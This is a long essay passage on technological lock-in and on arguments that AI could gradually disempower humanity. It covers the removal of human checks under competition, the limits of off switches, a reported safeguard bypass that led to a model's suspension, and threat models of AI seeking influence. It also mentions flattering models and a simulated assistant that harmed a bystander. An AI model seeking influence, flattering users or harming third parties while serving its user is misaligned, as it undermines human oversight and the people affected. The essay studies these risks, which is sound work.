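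Arthur's numbers also illustrate another drawback of waiting for evidence. People who use A learn about its faults, but they learn nothing about B because nobody is using it. A hospital that has used one triage program for ten years can know its faults in detail and still not know whether another would be better, because its managers have only the seller's claims about the alternative.

Collingridge's dilemma can apply to software too. A programmer can change a formula in an afternoon, but the staffing levels, contracts and budgets that an organisation has built around it are harder to change. The dilemma explains why well-meaning people act too late, but some people know about the harm in time and go ahead anyway. Robodebt's officials, for example, were warned while averaging was still easy to drop.

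### When competitors remove oversight together

Competition can produce a bad result even when everyone understands the situation. Suppose two insurers use AI systems to decide claims and employ people to check the decisions. Each earns £10 million a year before the costs of checking and errors. Checking costs £2 million. A firm that stops checking loses £4 million to errors its checkers would have caught. If only one firm stops, its lower prices and faster decisions take £3 million of business from the other. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of pounds, with Firm 1's first.

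| | Firm 2 keeps checking | Firm 2 stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps checking | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Firm 1 stops checking | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Firm 2 keeps checking, Firm 1 makes 9 by stopping and 8 by continuing. If Firm 2 stops, Firm 1 makes 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. Firm 1 makes more by stopping in both cases, and so does Firm 2. Both firms therefore stop checking and make 6 each, though both would prefer the 8 they each made before.

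This result holds only if errors cost a firm more than checking does (4 against 2) but less than checking and the business at stake combined (2 + 3 = 5). Dropping the checks would be a sensible saving if errors cost less than checking. If fines raised the cost of errors to 6, each firm would keep its checkers whatever the other did.

Both firms in this game would welcome a rule that made them check, but they would not if somebody else paid for most of their mistakes. Suppose that £3 million of each firm's £4 million in errors falls on customers whose claims were wrongly rejected. With no checks, each firm then makes £9 million, more than the £8 million it makes when both check, so neither has any reason to want the checkers back.

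The game also contains no lock-in yet, since a new law could restore the checks next year. That changes if skills fade, as P3 predicts. Suppose the experienced checkers have gone after ten years, and checking properly would cost £5 million a year. In the original game, each firm would then make 5 with checks and 6 without, so even a binding agreement to check would no longer appeal to them, though the errors would be just as costly as before.

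*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar process across a whole economy. Managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose out to competitors who accept it. Business then speeds up until people need more AI to keep pace. Systems that began by writing emails go on to run departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take over, and they would lose their livelihoods if they switched the systems off. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone seizing power.

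The insurers' game supports the first part of this account, at least where errors are cheap enough for firms to tolerate. The later claim, that the entanglement becomes irreversible, rests on reasoning and a comparison with power grids, which no country can shut off without immense harm. But countries have closed coal-fired power stations and connected wind farms to the same grids. A society can depend completely on electricity and still change how it generates power. Hendrycks and colleagues need to show that AI will be harder to replace piece by piece, and the loss of skill they describe is the best reason to think so.

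### Stopping a system on paper and in practice

The director of an ambulance service that depends on its dispatch software can legally cancel the contract, and a technician can switch the software off. But the director will not order this unless keeping the software would be worse than losing it.

In a chapter of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* on why an off switch may not be enough, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, people who still know the work and rehearsed changeover procedures all make stopping easier.

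Dependence is only one of the obstacles to stopping a system that Sienicki and Sienicki discuss. People also have to notice the problem, find out which systems are causing it, and have someone with the power to act. Different organisations may be running copies of the same program, so stopping one leaves the others running. Stopping the source also does not undo what people have already done with its output. When Australia stopped raising Robodebt debts based on averaged income alone, for example, it still had to cancel the existing ones. Sienicki and Sienicki use these factors to organise the question and do not measure them. The factors are still more useful than asking whether an off switch exists, because an organisation can check each one before it needs to stop a system.

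### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its newest models within hours. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Amazon researchers then reported a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic recorded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June.

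The government's order to stop the model covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a program that detects the reported trick and passes such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company says this works in more than 99 per cent of test cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to security commitments.

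Anthropic had the most obvious interest in the model's quick return, and it disputed the grounds for the order. It argued that rival models could find the same software flaws, and that hardly any advanced model could stay on sale if every isolated weakness led to a withdrawal. Its customers wanted the model back too, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes AI developers as eagerly awaiting it. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes complaints from some of them after its return about a temporary usage limit and about the new safeguard blocking harmless programming work.

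None of these reports records how many people switched to another model during those 18 days, how long it took them, or what work they had to abandon. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes an Indian software executive, Ashish Tandon, who said that a technology hundreds of millions of people used had vanished "inside ninety minutes". This overstates the loss, and the same article says that developers in India had only recently begun to experiment with Fable 5.

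The suspension shows that a government could stop a prominent AI product quickly and that its maker could repair and restore it. The suspension is a poor test of P5, because nobody can lose their skills or dismantle their fallbacks in three days. A better test would be the sudden loss of a model that hospitals or banks had built their work around for years, with no older version available.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused its most capable models' use of tools (other software that a model can operate). This case is different because the company was interrupting its own systems and could decide when to restart them. A developer's willingness to do that is weak evidence that its customers could manage without the same systems.

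Spending figures from after Fable 5's return give some idea of how easily companies change models. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian news report, cites data from the payments company Ramp on 70,000 American firms. Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools rose fast, then levelled off at 11 per cent. Firms kept the expensive model for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to cheaper ones, including Anthropic's older models and open models from China.

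The report is second-hand and concerns price, not a forced withdrawal. It does suggest that lock-in to any single AI model is still weak, since firms can move routine work to a Chinese competitor to save money. But these firms were replacing one AI model with another. Neither the suspension nor the price of Fable 5 forced them to test whether they could go back to having people do the work.

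## Whether technology as a whole escapes human control

Lock-in can explain why people keep a particular keyboard or coal wagon. Some writers make the larger claim that technology as a whole develops according to its own requirements and people merely adjust to it. If this thesis of technological autonomy is true, C1 follows easily, because nobody could steer automated systems towards human needs. Most attempts at reform would also be pointless. But the thesis has strong and weak versions, and the weak ones have much better support.

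### Ellul's claim about efficiency

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a very strong version of the claim that technology escapes human control in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954). He wrote about "technique", meaning any method that people have worked out rationally to be as efficient as possible, which includes filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines. Ellul thought that modern people compare methods only by their results and automatically adopt whichever proves more efficient. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, quotes his view that a person can "decide only in favor of the technique that gives the maximum efficiency". Ellul denied that this is a choice at all, since a machine could make the same selection.

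Efficiency is output divided by input, so somebody has to decide which output to count before anyone can say which method is most efficient, even though the calculation itself may be automatic. Suppose one lane of a road can carry either 1,500 cars an hour with 1.2 people in each, or 100 buses with 40 people in each. An engineer who counts vehicles will give the lane to cars, but one who counts people will give it to buses, which carry 4,000 people an hour compared with 1,800 for the cars.

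Owners also adopt inefficient machines when it suits them. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, retells the historian Robert Ozanne's account of Cyrus McCormick II, who spent about $500,000 in the mid-1880s on new moulding machines for his harvesting-machine factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled men could run them, and McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had helped him destroy the union.

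Ellul could reply that breaking a union is also a technique, with its own standard of efficiency, but that defense would make his theory impossible to refute. Winner learned a great deal from Ellul but complains that Ellul's idea of technique can be stretched to cover any subject and absorb any contrary example. For instance, Ellul treats even public opinion, which might seem to check technical progress, as a product of technique.

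### The technological imperative

Winner's own theory is more careful. He accepts that people want things and make decisions at every step, and asks why they so often go further than they meant to. Part of his answer is the technological imperative, the idea that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". He insists that no occult force is involved. Anyone who wants a device to work has to supply whatever it needs, then whatever those supplies need, and so on. He borrows an example from the historian David Landes. The textile machines of the industrial revolution needed coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal and engines. Moving all of this took railways, which also needed iron.

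A city goes through a similar process when it adopts the car. The first drivers need petrol, mechanics and better roads. As their numbers grow, the council widens streets, installs traffic lights and makes developers include parking in every new block of flats, even for tenants who don't drive. Shops move to the edge of town, where parking is easy. Buses lose passengers and run less often, so more people buy cars. The council now has to repair hundreds of miles of road, and a proposal to stop would seem absurd.

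The mayor's position illustrates Winner's claim that once people depend on a system for the basics of life, supplying what it needs becomes a moral duty, and anyone who questions that duty looks malicious or mad. Yet nobody in the city voted to take on that duty when the first cars arrived.

The necessity is conditional, though. A city with cars must have some roads, but it can still choose how many to build, who pays for parking and whether buses get their own lane. Rich cities where people can buy the same cars have chosen differently, which is why it is easy to live without a car in Copenhagen and hard in Houston. The imperative explains why cars bring obligations, but not why some cities take on many more than others.

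Winner also explains why people seldom work out the obligations in advance. He describes the unintended consequences of technology as "not not intended". People rarely intend the harm, but they also seldom plan to prevent it, because they expect most surprises to be good and accept that some will be bad. "Nobody chose" is therefore a weaker excuse in C1 than it sounds, because the council chose not to ask what would happen to the buses, even though it did not choose to ruin them.

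### Reverse adaptation

People sometimes change their goals to suit the means they have. Winner calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In one of his examples, the desire to move about becomes the desire to own a car. The desire for a car is real, and sensible in a city built for cars. But a car is what Max-Neef would call a satisfier, a way of meeting a need, and people in another city might meet the same need with a tram.

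Officials can adapt in the same way. Suppose the city's engineers want people to be able to reach work, shops and hospitals, and use the speed of traffic as a proxy. They widen a road, traffic speeds up, and old people can no longer cross on foot to see their doctor. An engineer who still cares about access can recognise this as a proxy failure, but one who has come to believe that roads exist to make traffic fast will see nothing wrong. Reverse adaptation is harder to correct than an ordinary proxy failure because people have lost the standard they would need to notice it.

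Winner saw something like this in American schools in the 1970s. The College Board's university entrance tests were multiple choice, so many pupils spent their time practising for that format. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the tests required it.

Large organisations may also change ends deliberately. Winner describes how they control their markets, influence the politicians who regulate them, create demand for what they sell and announce crises that justify their own expansion. They also look for new missions when the old ones run out. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, journeys to other planets and colonies in space. Winner thought these proposals all rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up such a capable team.

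People's wants have always depended on what was available, which is a difficulty for the theory. Nobody wanted to telephone her sister before telephones existed, and it would be odd to call that wish a corruption now. Winner replies that companies now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did before, but he has no measurements to support this. It would be better to ask whether the new goal still serves the need behind the old one. Telephones help sisters keep in touch, but faster traffic doesn't help a woman who can't cross the road to see her doctor.

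People can also restore the original purpose. Environmental reviewers in California used to treat delays to drivers as a harm, which counted against new flats in busy districts. A 2013 law set out to change this, and since 2020 reviewers have instead assessed how much driving a project would cause.

### Fear of breakdown

Winner borrows the term apraxia from medicine, where it means the inability to make coordinated movements. He uses it for cases when one important part of a large technical system stops and the rest stops too or falls into chaos, as in the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast. Perrow later analysed such failures in more detail, but Winner noticed their political effect. Planners regard a breakdown as the ultimate horror, much as Thomas Hobbes regarded life without government, so keeping the system running becomes a duty that takes priority over any complaint about what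 it does.

The danger of a sudden failure can make a persistent one harder to correct. Suppose critics show that a welfare agency's software underpays disabled people. The agency can answer that switching it off would leave a million families without money next week, and that may well be true. The more people a shutdown would hurt, the less pressure the agency is under to run the software well.

Ignorance makes technology even harder to control. Winner argues that as total knowledge grows, each person understands a smaller share of what her life depends on. Specialists know their own part and trust others for the rest. This is often harmless, since nobody needs to understand plumbing to run a bath. It becomes a problem when people want to change the system but can't tell which parts are essential, because they then have to trust an expert who says that every part is.

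An expert who says a system cannot be stopped may be wrong. On 1 August 1914, as Germany began to mobilise, Kaiser Wilhelm heard that Britain might be willing to keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the arrangements had taken a year to complete. Just one of the forty army corps needed 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies. Winner, who takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, presents it as a case of a machine that its own commander could not stop. But Tuchman points to evidence that Germany could have halted the plan, so Moltke may only have believed that he had no choice.

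Dotson (2015) asks how people come to see a technology as unavoidable. Language may contribute to this belief. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses US Senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video "AI could wipe out the working class". The video's title presents AI as the actor, although employers would decide whom to dismiss.

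Winner calls the way societies treat technology "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, which he contrasts with determinism. He compares modern citizens to delegates who sleep through the convention that is writing their constitution. This is a much weaker claim than Ellul's, because it allows that societies could start paying attention to how they treat technology.

### How people shape technologies

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that technology has no direction of its own. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. When air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, sporting cyclists, who did not think vibration was a problem, laughed at them. They accepted the tyres as a way to go faster after riders using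 them began to win races. By the end of the century most people had settled on a low bicycle with air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the groups with an interest in a device decide what it is for and what counts as working.

This is good evidence against the idea that engineers discover the one best design, but it does not show that everyone affected by a device has a say in it. Winner describes a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had plotted these outcomes. The farmworkers had a lot at stake but little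 influence over the machine.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that the people a technology affects should help to design it. *Momentum*, an essay on his website, starts from the premise that technology "is not fate but depends on our choices", but adds that people are not free to make whatever they please. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Bursting boilers killed or injured thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, while shipowners protested that safer ones would cost too much. Congress imposed effective standards in 1852, and explosions became much rarer. Engineers came to treat the standards as part of the definition of a boiler, so the conflict between safety and efficiency largely disappeared.

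Disabled Americans achieved something similar. Winner points out that buses, buildings and pavements had excluded many of them from public life, mostly through neglect. In the 1970s they organised to draw attention to this, and designers began to rebuild these structures and vehicles. Such cases show that democratic design is possible, but the affected people had to fight for it after the harm was done.

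Societies have also refused technologies or given them up. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an *American Heritage* interview with the historian Thomas Hughes, reports that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for years. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Anglo-French Concorde retired in 2003, although some people in the 1970s thought supersonic airliners were inevitable. Winner quotes one who was sure that "Mankind is simply not going to sit back with the Boeing 747". In 2003 Seoul began to demolish an elevated motorway through its centre, and later restored the stream underneath.

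These cases refute the claim that societies can never reject a technology. They count less against the weaker versions of technological autonomy, because the English towns eventually got electricity, Concorde was expensive as well as noisy, and people in Seoul kept driving after the city gave up a road.

### Technological momentum

In *Technological momentum*, Hughes (1994) takes a position between determinism and social construction. As a system grows larger and older, society influences it less and it influences society more. His systems include people and institutions as well as equipment, so an electricity system includes power companies and the banks that lend to them. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that, in his view, the course of such a system depends on social pressures as well as on what the science and the materials allow, and that the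 system does not drive itself.

Technological systems gain momentum as people commit to them. As The Society Pages describes it, people invest money in factories and emotion in careers, equipment accumulates, and habit and dependence grow until the system resists change. During the First World War, for example, the American government began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished. The government now had a dam that had lost its original purpose, so politicians argued for years about how to use it, and in 1933 it became part of a public power scheme for the whole Tennessee valley.

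Like Arthur's model, the momentum account treats early choices as the most important, but it also covers the careers and institutions that grow up around a technology. It allows for change too, since a heavy object will turn if pushed hard enough, and nationalisation provided that push for Britain's coal wagons. The metaphor's weakness is that nobody can measure a technology's momentum directly, so people often find out how much it has only by trying to change it.

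### Competition as a filter

Momentum explains why old systems persist, but not why so many societies adopt the same new ones. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that people may choose technologies for all sorts of reasons, but military and economic competition affects which choices last. A country with weaker weapons may lose a war, and a firm with higher costs may lose its customers, so others copy the winners. Dafoe thinks technological determinism deserves more respect than scholars give it. He reviewed 60 works from three leading journals and found that they mostly used the term to dismiss other people's claims.

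Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that use a new method and grow by 10 per cent a year. The other half comes from firms that refuse the method on principle and grow by 4 per cent. Even if no manager changes her mind, the firms using the method will produce about 75 per cent of the output after 20 years and about 90 per cent after 40.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, largely because they study different scales. A researcher who watches one workshop for five years will see people argue and make choices, while one who compares countries over two centuries will see nearly all of them acquire railways, rifles and electricity.

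Competition leaves many choices about technology open, however. It may push every large country to have an air force, but it hardly determines whether a city has cycle lanes. It also creates this pressure only where rivals can reach one another. Japan's rulers tightly restricted firearms for more than two centuries, though historians disagree about how far the Japanese gave up guns. The rulers could do this while no foreign power threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

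Rivals can also agree to limit competition. Companies gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. A company that stopped alone might have lost business to its competitors, but the agreement restricted them too.

### What the argument needs

None of the premises P1 to P5 requires technology to have a will or direction of its own. P1 requires designers who use proxies, and P2 requires people who lack the power to correct them. P3 and P4 concern lost skills and shared equipment. P5 comes closest to technological autonomy, but it requires only that leaving becomes harder with time. Old equipment can have that effect, as in Hughes's account of momentum, and so can competition between rivals, as in Dafoe's. Either is enough alone, and in both accounts people make all the decisions.

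C1 follows from the premises if no one can change course alone. A driver who sells her car does not bring back the bus, and an insurer that keeps its checkers loses business to one that doesn't. But both can change course if others act too, because a council can restore the bus and a law can require both insurers to check.

The Australian government could have ended Robodebt on its own at any time, but kept it going because it wanted the savings. Only the people who received the debts had no power to change it. Runaway technology is not needed to explain why the scheme continued, and blaming it would have given ministers an excuse.

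## The argument that dependence could end in permanent loss of human influence

Robodebt lasted more than four years, but throughout that time a court could rule against it, voters could remove its ministers and officials could switch it off. For C2 to be true, courts, voters and officials would all have to lose that kind of power permanently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power. They also presented a version at a 2025 machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for defending a view rather than reporting new results.

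### The six claims

The argument is about economies, states and cultures. Kulveit and colleagues call these systems aligned to the extent that people get what they want from them, a looser standard than meeting people's needs. Their argument has six claims.

- G1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
- G2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
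- G3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
- G4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
- G5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
- G6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may be unable to recover or even to keep themselves alive.

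G4 is close to P1, the premise about proxies. The new idea is in G2, and most of the argument depends on it.

### Why institutions have needed people

A woman in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, though few of them have ever thought about her. She can pay for it because somebody pays her for her own work. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and that payments for labour have stayed at about 60 per cent of it for over a century. People are therefore on both sides of most transactions. If AI did most of the work, companies would no longer need to pay her, and without wages she could not pay anyone to grow coffee.

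Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Governments also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because army and KGB units would not storm the Russian parliament.

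Ideas have had to spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limited how much harm it could do. AI systems that write, select and pass on content could keep such a belief in circulation even if no human believed it.

The figures for spending and wages measure how much the American economy involves people, but they don't establish that this is why it serves them. Consider a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year and pays 60 to workers and 40 to owners. If AI doubled output to 200 but wages fell to 20, owners would receive 180 and workers without shares would lose two-thirds of their income. A 25 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise 45 units, enough to bring the workers' total to 65, which is more than they had at the start. But workers might not be able to get the tax passed once employers and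 the government had stopped needing them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. If people direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100, and later 180 in an economy of 1,000, they can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 90 to 18 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now reach wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

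Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even as entertainment cost almost nothing. Suppliers might also stop producing goods that only people use because supplying machines had become more profitable.

Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct resources to their own ends. This is hard to accept as it stands, because Icelanders direct a tiny share of the world economy and do not lack anything they need as a result. But their comfort depends on larger countries leaving them alone. Relative disempowerment seems dangerous mainly because it could remove people's protection against absolute disempowerment.

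Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks losing control would be a catastrophe even if AI acted in humanity's best interests. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. As AI improves, people who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results, so they hand over more decisions and lose the skill of making them. He assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, takes nearly the opposite view. It points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

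Doyal and Gough's account of needs suggests a position between these views. Autonomy is a basic need, but taking good advice does not destroy it. A patient who follows her doctor's recommendations can still find another doctor, whereas a person under guardianship cannot dismiss the guardian. Handing over decisions becomes dangerous when people can't take them back. The law could prevent them from doing so, but so could losing the skill to make those decisions.

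### How failure in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let these systems correct one another can also spread harm. States regulate companies, and public opinion restrains states, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI companies replace most workers, and the government taxes the companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but their economic security now depends entirely on a government that has less reason to listen to them. It no longer needs their taxes, they can no longer put pressure on it by going on strike, and it could cut their payments without losing revenue.

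Giving the state more power over culture to protect people from manipulation by AI has a similar drawback, because a government that decides what people may see can also hide its own failures. Humans could lose influence without anyone planning it, because companies want cheaper work, governments want stronger armies and lonely people want company, and AI offers something to all of them.

### Three related arguments

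Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) makes an earlier case for a slow catastrophe, applying P1 to a whole civilisation. In its first part, he argues that machine learning increases people's ability to get what they can measure much faster than their ability to get what they can't. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Society would gradually shift to pursuing the measurable goals, and people would find it increasingly hard to redirect it.

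The second part of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers treat his argument as a restatement of this scenario. The complaint is fair, because his argument does not require any AI system to seek influence.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's survey of large-scale AI risks (2023) describes a "production web" in which companies automate their work to move faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually the companies supply one another and need neither human workers nor human customers. They then have no business reason to protect people, and they become harmful.

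Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, as summarized by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, ends instead in irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh expects several lesser harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, to build up and reinforce one another, wearing down society's resilience until a shock causes the collapse.

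| Account | Main cause | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first part | AI pursues what people can measure | Society pursues the wrong goals and people cannot redirect it |
| Critch and Russell | Automated companies need only one another | Industry harms people and has no reason to stop |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | A shock brings sudden collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer need people | Institutions keep working but stop serving people |

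These differences affect what would prevent each outcome. Perfect measures of human welfare would remove the main cause in Christiano's account, but a government with such measures could still have no reason to act on them. A more resilient society might survive the shock Kasirzadeh describes, but resilience would not help against institutions that run smoothly for someone else's benefit. Critch and Russell's account is closest to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who extend the same reasoning from companies to states and culture.

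### Do states serve citizens only because they need them?

The main historical evidence for G2 and G3 comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. They can stay in power by sharing the money with the army and a small elite.

Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Its example suggests that established laws, parties and habits can protect people after their government comes to depend less on their taxes. Political scientists also dispute how far oil weakens democracy, since many oil-rich autocracies were autocracies before they found oil. And governments support severely disabled people who will never pay much tax or serve in an army.

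Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. People gain influence from being needed only when they can refuse to cooperate, as strikers and mutinous soldiers do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they state that human involvement accounts for most of the alignment between states and citizens. Human involvement is probably one important cause among several.

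The comparison with oil may also understate the danger. However much oil money a dictator has, he still needs police officers and has to worry about whether they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could do much of the surveillance and fighting itself, and could detect a protest movement before it grew. A government with such a force would be free of this constraint, which every rentier state still has.

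### Would ownership and votes be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether humans would lose economic power if they lost their wages. If AI systems do all the work but own nothing, the income they generate goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can always build more systems. If their wages stay high, governments can tax them. On this view, a small group of people may end up extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole does not lose control.

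In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic makes a similar point about shareholders. A co-author of the paper had remarked that he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing. The critic replied that modern shareholders get their profits anyway, and could not see what would take those profits away, as the argument requires. The co-author thought rights for AI systems mattered most here, and expected the critic's assumptions to fail there first. If AI systems could own property, human owners would no longer receive all the income.

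Ownership may also protect people's comfort better than their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent, the family will have about 2.4 times its original wealth after 30 years, but its share of the economy will have fallen to about a seventh of what it was. Someone invested in the whole market avoids this problem as long as new companies sell shares to the public, but most people own too little to live on.

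*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments could tax AI and give everyone money to invest, on condition that they spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year. This is better than a yearly payment, but people would still rely on courts and police to protect their accounts, and a government strong enough to create the accounts could also confiscate them.

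Votes have the same weakness, since somebody has to carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues imagine elections continuing while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The LessWrong critic asks what would stop a politician from winning office by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served machines. This objection is a serious problem for the most extreme scenario, because hunger is easy to notice, but less so for relative disempowerment, in which voters might be comfortable and see no emergency.

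If the critics are right, power would probably become concentrated among a small group of business owners and officials. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that the loss of all human power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if developers have made AI do what they intend. Some people would then keep their influence, but everyone outside the small group would still lose it. The loss would also be less certain to be permanent, because those few could still change course if they wanted to.

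### Would faithful AI systems prevent it?

Another LessWrong critic thinks the problem largely disappears if each AI system faithfully does what its user or owner wants. A minister or shareholder could ask whether they were losing control, and a truthful system would answer and suggest what to do. Powerful people want to stay powerful, so at least some of them would ask and act on the answer. A co-author granted that the paper had not directly addressed this objection and that faithful systems might be enough.

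The co-author's main worry was that competition would continue. The two insurers that stop checking their AI systems' decisions show why advice may not be enough. An honest adviser would still have to tell each firm to drop its checkers, though it could also draft an agreement for both to keep them. If the errors mostly hurt customers, neither firm would want that agreement, and faithful advisers would help both continue without checkers.

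*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives some support to this concern about third parties. It describes a small simulation in which an AI assistant helped one user while a bystander was present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer the user's goal, it reduced the bystander's power in 96 per cent of the generated settings, compared with 27 per cent when it tried to increase the user's own power to act. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The settings are far simpler than an economy, so the percentages don't measure how often this would happen in real life, but they show that an assistant can harm one person by faithfully serving another, even without malice.

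Kulveit and colleagues also expect institutions, not individuals, to control most AI systems. A system that faithfully served a ministry or company would help it pursue its budget or profits, even when these conflicted with the interests of the people inside it. In the forum discussion, a co-author argued that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. The critic replied that board members would still notice a threat to their own power. Each description fits some organisations.

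People might also prefer not to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which tries to build the best case for the theory, describes a scenario in which companies sell AI that flatters customers and plays down distant risks. This is plausible, since some early users liked OpenAI's flattering model. Even if some people insisted on honest advice, they could not stop a race on their own. One forum participant gives the example of a treaty to keep human oversight of AI. If half of the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate it and the other half refuse, the race continues.

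The essay's author found this case more convincing than expected but still doubted it. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. The essay also argues that the theory requires AI systems to be somewhat misaligned without seeking power, a condition that may not last. If the systems are reasonably faithful, companies could put millions of them to work making AI even more faithful.

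Faithful AI would therefore make C2 less likely, mainly by warning people in time and helping them reach agreements. It would not give influence to people the systems' owners had no reason to help. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in individual conversations with Claude. They describe the loss that Kulveit and colleagues discuss as more permanent and structural.

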